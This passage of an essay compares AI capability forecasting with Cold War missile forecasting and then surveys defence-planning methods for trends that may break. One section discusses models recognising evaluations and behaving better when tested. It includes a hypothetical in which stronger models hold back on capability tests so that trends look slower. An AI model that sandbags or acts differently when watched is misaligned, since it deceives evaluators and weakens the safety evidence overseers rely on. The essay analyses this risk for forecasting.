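| Forecasters overcorrect their last error | Officials underestimated Soviet missiles after the missile gap | Forecasters revised their dates sharply in 2025 and 2026 | Partly |

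### Tests that drift from real work

Analysts in 2022 relied on Russia's spending and its share of modern equipment, which turned out to be poor guides to how its army would fight. AI forecasters similarly rely on benchmarks, and Naam estimates that, at 80% success, time horizons derived from benchmarks are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

AI benchmarks drift partly because developers tune their models to do well on them. Test questions also leak into the text that models learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

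Costa adds that a score depends on the whole set-up, including the prompts, the computing budget and the marker. Using a different AI model to mark the same answers can change the scores.

AI forecasters have a second measure, which missile analysts lacked. OpenAI's records of delegated work suggest that at 50% success, performance on real tasks has improved nearly as fast as on benchmarks. The drift between benchmarks and real tasks has therefore mainly made benchmarks a poor guide to what models can do today. It is less clear how much the drift distorts estimates of the pace of improvement.

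### Chips, power, money and data

The rise in AI ability depends on chips, electricity, money and data, just as the rise in aircraft speed depended on materials that could stand the heat and governments willing to pay. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

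At those rates, the share of each year's new computing power that the largest training run needs doubles every year. If that share were 2% today, it would reach 100% in less than six years. Companies can delay this by training for longer or buying a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total, but no company can keep increasing its share for ever.

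Slower growth in training compute would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it. Suppose half of AI progress comes from training compute and half from better methods, and compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute then grows 43% more slowly and overall progress is about 22% slower. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 4.6 months.

Electricity is a tighter limit for any single site. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts then under discussion could support training runs 500 to 15,000 times as large as GPT-4's. If training runs grew fivefold a year from GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, they would reach the low end of that range in 2026 and the high end in 2028. Companies can exceed that limit by spreading a run over several sites.

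Forecasts that these limits would soon take effect have tended to be too early. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because larger data centres take longer to build, and cited a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site. Epoch AI now expects that by January 2028 Hyperion will have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site.

Money may be harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at that rate, so the trend depends more on investors' confidence. In August, however, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion.

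Developers need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so a company that is short of chips has to choose between the two. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The capacity to run AI agents still grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes Anthropic tightening its peak-hour usage limits and OpenAI starting to close its video service, Sora.

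Forecasters disagree most about whether there will be enough training data. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that companies could probably get enough by using AI-generated text, images and video. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, and expects human-written text to run out at about the time growth in training compute becomes three to four times slower, between 2027 and 2029. The essay estimates that matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release might then take 20 to 25 years, unless training models to reason gives them broad new abilities.

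### Research that speeds itself up

AI models now help researchers build better models, whereas faster aircraft did not help engineers design still faster ones. METR's assessment suggests that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help the models must be giving if it has.

Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers find better algorithms by thinking and by running experiments. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, then

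speed of improvement = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same chips, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. That is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's employees reported, though METR gave those reports little weight.

The trend could now speed up or slow down, depending on whether AI's contribution grows faster than research gets harder. If AI's contribution grows faster, Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A forecaster who extends the current trend assumes the two effects will roughly balance.

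### Deliberate slowing

The Soviet warhead forecasts missed a plateau that planners had chosen years earlier. A few companies and governments could likewise choose to slow AI, and in 2026 some of them began to discuss it openly. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer.

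On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but wants laws that would limit how fast AI improves AI. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

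The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the new model is delayed.

Waiting periods have a larger effect if companies apply them to every improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

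| Wait before a new model may help with research | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3½–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. All these figures come from one forecasting model, whose August version did not predict the research speed-up that METR's findings implied. If progress is now faster than the forecasting model assumed, the delays could be even shorter.

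A forecaster would struggle to see such a delay in the data. If every company stopped for six weeks, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would end up about 23% shorter than the trend line. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 was many times larger than that gap. A delay at one company would show even less, because another company's model would soon take the lead. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei notes in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

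AI forecasts reach the people who set the pace of AI development. Podvig found that mainly internal pressures drove the Soviet build-up, so American forecasts probably had little effect on it. The AI employees' statement, however, cites the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Forecasts can also speed up AI development, since Sarma and colleagues write that models of AI progress increasingly shape investment. AI forecasting only partly shares this condition because the slowing so far is tiny and public, while the Soviet plateau was large and secret. A law that let an agency lengthen the waiting period could change that, though forecasters would know about the law in advance.

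### Companies that hold the evidence

During the missile gap, the Army, the Navy and the CIA could challenge the Air Force's figures because they had the same evidence. Few outsiders can challenge figures about AI in this way. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. METR could say only that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information.

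Anthropic's safety policy gives it a stake in its estimate of how fast its models are improving. Cotra explains that the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Anthropic reaches when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Its private estimate in August was just below the threshold, and Brinsa reports that the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

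AI companies have conflicting incentives. Fast progress attracts investors, a figure below the threshold avoids obligations, and warnings about danger may bring either regulation or admiration. Air Force analysts had an obvious reason to estimate high, so readers could discount their numbers, but it is much harder to know which way to correct an AI company's figures. Outside reviews help. In May, for example, METR concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

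Public test results are less exposed to this problem, since only one of the quantitative results in Costa's audit came from a vendor. But most came from METR, and Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally.

### A thin record and fast corrections

AI forecasters have only a few years of data, and even less at the top of the capability range. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a three-year forecast based on three years of data has a typical error about a third larger than one based on 20 years of data. The newest models also affect the trend's slope most, and outsiders often can't test them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but the company's unreleased models rule this out.

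When evidence is thin, people make large changes to their forecasts at once. Sarma and colleagues describe two surveys of AI researchers, conducted a year apart. In the second, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the first, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 48 years earlier. They think the signal is stronger because prediction markets and models based on compute moved the same way. But those methods are not fully independent, since the people behind them saw the same new AI systems.

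There is some evidence that AI forecasters overcorrect. Greenblatt expected slower growth after GPT-5 and was soon proved wrong, and Cotra's revised forecast of March 2026 now looks too high. But most revisions towards faster progress have so far been in the right direction. AI forecasters also learn of a mistake within months, whereas American officials underestimated Soviet missiles for ten years, so AI forecasting shares this condition only partly.

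### Advantages that missile analysts lacked

AI forecasters can test many of the systems they make forecasts about. METR, for example, retested 14 models when it changed its tasks, whereas American analysts in 1959 could not test Soviet missiles. Researchers also publish new measurements of AI systems every few weeks or months, while American intelligence agencies took nearly four years, from late 1957 to September 1961, to bring their estimate of Soviet launchers close to the truth.

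Quick feedback lets forecasters notice a change in slope sooner. In the invented missile example, the forecast took 16 years to reach twice the true range after the pace halved. If the doubling time for AI's time horizon lengthened from four months to eight, the forecast would reach twice the true horizon after only eight months.

But fast growth also makes forecast errors larger. Epoch AI estimates that companies need about 2.1 years to build a gigawatt data centre. If AI's time horizon began growing half as fast just after a company committed to building one, a forecast of the time horizon at the opening date would be about nine times too high. After a similar slowdown, a tank designer's forecast for 20 years ahead, based on a trend that had doubled every eight years, would be only 2.4 times too high.

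AI forecasters also have a problem that weapons testers do not, because a model, unlike a missile, can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently as a result. The nearest defence parallel is an opponent who knows they are being watched. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev told his son that the number of Soviet missiles mattered less than American belief in them.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. According to an automated summary on the news site PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence that it is safe. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is.

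This probably matters less for tests of ability, since developers train models to succeed at tasks. But if stronger models recognised tests more often and held back, the measured trend would be wrong. Suppose models' true horizon doubles three times in a year, but by the end the newest model shows only half of its true horizon. The tests would record two doublings, so the doubling time would appear to be six months instead of four. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the error.

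### Why extrapolation has still beaten its critics

The strongest objection to this argument is that people who extended trend lines have usually done better than people who gave reasons why the lines would bend. Trend forecasts beat expert opinion in Mullins's set of long-range forecasts, and a mechanical trend rule beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. METR's findings about Anthropic are a recent example. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace. Extrapolating Anthropic's own data on automation would have come closer to what METR found.

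The objection is right that the trend line is still the best single guess. The conditions do not justify replacing it with a hunch that progress will slow, and several such forecasts have already failed.

But a forecaster can have a good average record even when the risk of a break is high. Suppose a trend has a 5% chance of breaking each year. Someone who extends it one year at a time will be right about 19 times in 20 and will beat most critics, but the chance of at least one break in the next ten years is about 40%. Aviation forecasters who extended the speed trend did well for half a century and then, after 1956, were badly wrong for decades.

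Nobody knows the yearly chance that an AI trend will break, and the six conditions can't be used to estimate it. But they are a reason to put wider margins around the trend line than its past scatter suggests. Because AI research may be starting to speed itself up, the margins need to widen towards earlier dates as well as later ones.

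## How to plan when a trend may break

Even when a forecast has wide margins of error, a planner still has to decide what to buy and when. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, advises planners to keep forecasting, but to design equipment and procedures as if their long-range forecasts will probably be wrong. He proposes five ways to do this and supports them with cases and arguments rather than tests.

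### Danzig's five remedies

Danzig's first remedy is to deliver weapons sooner after the decision to build them, so that planners don't have to predict as far ahead. Roadside bombs caused 50–80% of American deaths in Iraq between mid-2005 and early 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on requests for the MRAP, a vehicle built to survive them, until late 2007. Danzig wants a second, faster purchasing process that the defence secretary can invoke in an emergency. This would leave less time to weigh objections, and some objections to the MRAP were sensible, such as that it tended to tip over.

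He would also delay some choices, such as a ship's software, until the last practical moment. This makes the contract vaguer, so costs are harder to estimate and rival bids are harder to compare.

Agile production means factories that can switch to a product nobody foresaw. Danzig's example in 2011 was a Pentagon programme that could make a million units of vaccine against an unknown virus within 16 weeks. This remedy has since had the most convincing test of the five. Scientists published the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus in January 2020, and by December regulators had authorised two messenger RNA vaccines, which developers can adapt to a new virus by changing the RNA sequence. That speed depended on years of earlier research, and on governments paying for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

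Danzig illustrates the value of adaptable equipment by contrasting the B-52 bomber with the F-22 fighter. The B-52 is essentially a flying box, and the Air Force has used it for missions its designers could not have imagined. The F-22 does one job superbly and would struggle to do others. Pentagon evaluators favour aircraft like the F-22 because they score performance in agreed scenarios and give no credit for flexibility. But a general-purpose design usually does worse at any one task, and the B-52 is a favourable example because it is famous for having lasted.

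Building for the short term means planning to replace some equipment within a few years of buying it, as people do with phones. The average American warship in 2011 had served for more than 20 years. The war in Ukraine provides some evidence for this approach, since both sides' drones and jammers went out of date within months. It is weaker evidence for ships, which take years to build. A force that replaces equipment more often also has to keep paying for new designs.

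Danzig's last remedy is diversity and competition. The Army wanted a 40,000-pound MRAP with heavy armour, while the Marine Corps wanted one closer to 16,000 pounds that its helicopters could lift. Together, the two designs covered more situations than either alone. To get this benefit, officials have to start more programmes than they can finish, then cancel some and take the blame for the waste.

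A ministry that relies on AI could combine several of these remedies by signing one-year contracts with two or three developers, choosing the model last, and writing its software so that one model can replace another. Integration would cost more, but the ministry would not be stuck with a model that competitors overtook within months.

### Assumption-based planning

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army. They thought extrapolation was a good basis for a plan if the most likely future had perhaps a 50% chance or better. When no single future is that likely, they start from the plan and ask what has to stay true for it to work.

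Suppose a government agency plans to open an office in October 2028 to test AI systems that can do a year's work unaided. It got the date by extending the trend in METR's chart. Leading models had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long. Reaching that would take 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

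The agency begins by listing the assumptions behind the plan, including those nobody wrote down. An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. The list might include the assumptions that the doubling time will stay at four months, that test scores track real work, and that developers will let outsiders test their newest models.

The next step is to identify which assumptions could plausibly fail before the plan ends, and how. Dewar and colleagues stress that planners should look for what could happen rather than predict what will. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which would not have looked like the most plausible way for it to fail. To get away from current trends, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep. Each could ask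 ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before describing the Army it needed. In the agency's case, the doubling time could shorten if AI speeds up research, or lengthen if money or chips run short.

The third step is to choose signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more likely to fail. The agency can calculate some:

| Doubling time from November 2026 | Horizon in May 2027 | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
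|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 320 hours | 2,560 hours | October 2027 |
| 4 months (the plan) | 113 hours | 320 hours | October 2028 |
| 8 months | 67 hours | 113 hours | August 2030 |

A measurement above about 190 hours in May 2027 would fit a two-month doubling time better than the plan's, and one below about 90 hours would fit an eight-month doubling time better. But METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the estimate to more than five times it, so one result could easily mislead. The agency could wait to check the result against a second measure, such as a company's record of delegated work, but it would lose time.

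Shaping actions are meant to prevent an assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be better. The agency has little influence over the pace of AI, but it could press for early access to unreleased models, or for a law that makes developers wait before using a new model in research.

Hedging actions prepare for the failure of an assumption. Dewar and colleagues recommend describing a world in which the assumption has already failed, planning for it, and then identifying what has to start now. In their example, the oil company Shell was considering an expensive platform in the Troll gas field. Its planners imagined a Soviet Union that opened up to the West and sold cheap gas to Europe. Shell therefore cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying oil companies at high prices. When the oil price collapsed, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

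To decide which actions can wait, planners compare the warning they expect with the time each action takes. Suppose the office needs 15 months to hire and train its staff. If the doubling time has already fallen to two months, a signpost in May 2027 would give only five months' warning, so the agency should recruit a core team now. If growth slows, the same signpost would give more than three years' warning, so the agency can safely wait to make any cuts. Recruiting the core team now costs a few salaries for people who may be underused until 2028 or later.

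Hedges can also undermine shaping actions. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack that standing firm would have prevented. Similarly, if a government secretly prepared to race ahead in case an agreement to slow AI collapsed, and others found out, its preparations could cause the collapse.

There is little evidence that assumption-based planning works. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term could prove that it does, and that following one plan over time would prove little without a competing plan for comparison. They count it a success because Army planners found it useful. The Shell story comes from a book by a former Shell planner, and the company was using scenarios rather than assumption-based planning.

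Echevarria thought the method was much better than planning for one most likely future, but doubted that planners would recognise the signposts. Around 1900, some 1,500 American firms made more than 3,000 kinds of car, and the signs pointed to steam. Petrol engines won even though they were noisy and expensive and needed a complicated transmission. He also warned that planners struggle to see their own assumptions, which is a reason to let outsiders draw up the list.

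The method also treats failures one at a time. Ten shaky assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues accept that nobody can study them all. In AI, some failures could easily happen together. A company whose research suddenly sped up might also keep its best models private for longer, so the agency would lose its measurements just when the doubling time changed.

### Strategic history and scored forecasts

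Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, thought planners should rely on history. In *Defense Planning for National Security* (2014), he argued that no data exist from the future, so defence planning can only be guesswork, however powerful the computers. He called "What will happen?" a foolish question. But he thought the situations strategists face recur in general form, so planners can ask what kinds of danger to prepare for. They also have to expect opponents to try to defeat whatever they prepare.

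Gray accepts that historical examples can illustrate a lesson but not prove it, which makes his approach easy to use and almost impossible to test. Beadle lists the misuse of historical analogies among six mental traps in defence planning, because people who think they know what happened last time stop judging probabilities carefully. The image of Afghanistan as the "graveyard of empires", for example, misled planners of the intervention there after 2001. Anyone who reasons from the missile gap to AI runs the same risk. Beadle recommends studying past operations in breadth, depth and context, which at least makes it harder to pick the one case that suits an argument.

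Beadle proposed a forecasting tournament to test planners' judgement, a test that Gray's method avoids. Until then, according to FFI (2018), Norway's defence research institute, nobody had measured how accurately the country's defence community forecast. In the tournament, which ran from 2017 to 2020, 1,375 officers, researchers and interested amateurs made 465,673 predictions on 240 questions, such as whether Russian military aircraft would violate Norwegian airspace within a year.

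The Norwegian participants were significantly less accurate than the Good Judgment Project's American volunteers. FFI (2022) attributes most of the gap to the rules. The Americans could update their forecasts daily, and many had training and teammates. The Norwegians worked alone and could forecast only in the week after a question appeared, which is closer to how defence planners work. When FFI compared forecasts made at the same point in time, the best forecasters in the two tournaments were about equally accurate. An institution may therefore gain more from finding good forecasters than from training everyone.

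That is evidence that tournaments can identify good short-range forecasters, but it does not show that those forecasters make better 20-year forecasts, or that ministries with tournaments buy better equipment. Tournaments also take up staff time and may embarrass senior people, which could make them hard to keep going.

### What AI forecasters already do

Some AI forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, already publish revisions in both directions. In their review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Sarma and colleagues consider it healthy that, in late 2025, some forecasters moved their dates later. FFI's results also support updating, though updated forecasts do better partly because events get easier to predict as they approach. Updating can also tempt forecasters to overreact to each new result.

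Conditioning a model on new evidence, as the AI Futures Project did in November, helps only if the model was already roughly right. Comparing several measures has already revealed the gap between benchmarks and real work, but maintaining them all takes a lot of resources. Unlike most defence scenarios, *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers, so people could grade it.

The April 2026 review found serious gaps in all this. Language models wrote most of its first draft, which its human authors then checked and revised. Danzig commented on the review, and like him, it recommends that planners prepare for a range of futures. It says that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential models of AI timelines, check their code for errors or test them with other assumptions. One well-known model depends on how much computing the human brain does, and estimates of that differ by factors of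 ten or more. Some benchmarks are not independent either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote problems for it were not told this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, agree in advance what would make them reassess their plans, and ask how the forecast dates would change under different policies. To improve forecasts, they recommend that funders bring in economists and historians, pay outsiders to look for flaws in the leading models, and support organisations that keep replacing outdated tests. They also recommend faster monitoring and want AI companies to track how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's records and METR's assessment of Anthropic partly meet the last recommendation.

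Most of these proposals rest only on argument and comparison with fields such as climate modelling. The evidence is better for tournaments on questions that close within six to 24 months. In one experiment from 2021 to 2023, both AI researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. The researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

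The review suggests that planners should rethink any long timeline once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. By November 2026 the leading models' 50% time horizon was one doubling short of two working weeks. But the review warns against automatic trip wires, because AI has passed many remarkable milestones without a dramatic change in policy, and people disagree about what each one means. It suggests matching the response to the type of risk instead. Governments should act on dangerous capabilities as soon as a model demonstrates them, but can wait for measurable job losses before paying workers extra support, provided they set up the programmes years ahead.

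Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest timelines most of their proposals would come too late. A tournament that opened in January 2027 with six-month questions would produce its first scores that July. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers the same year.
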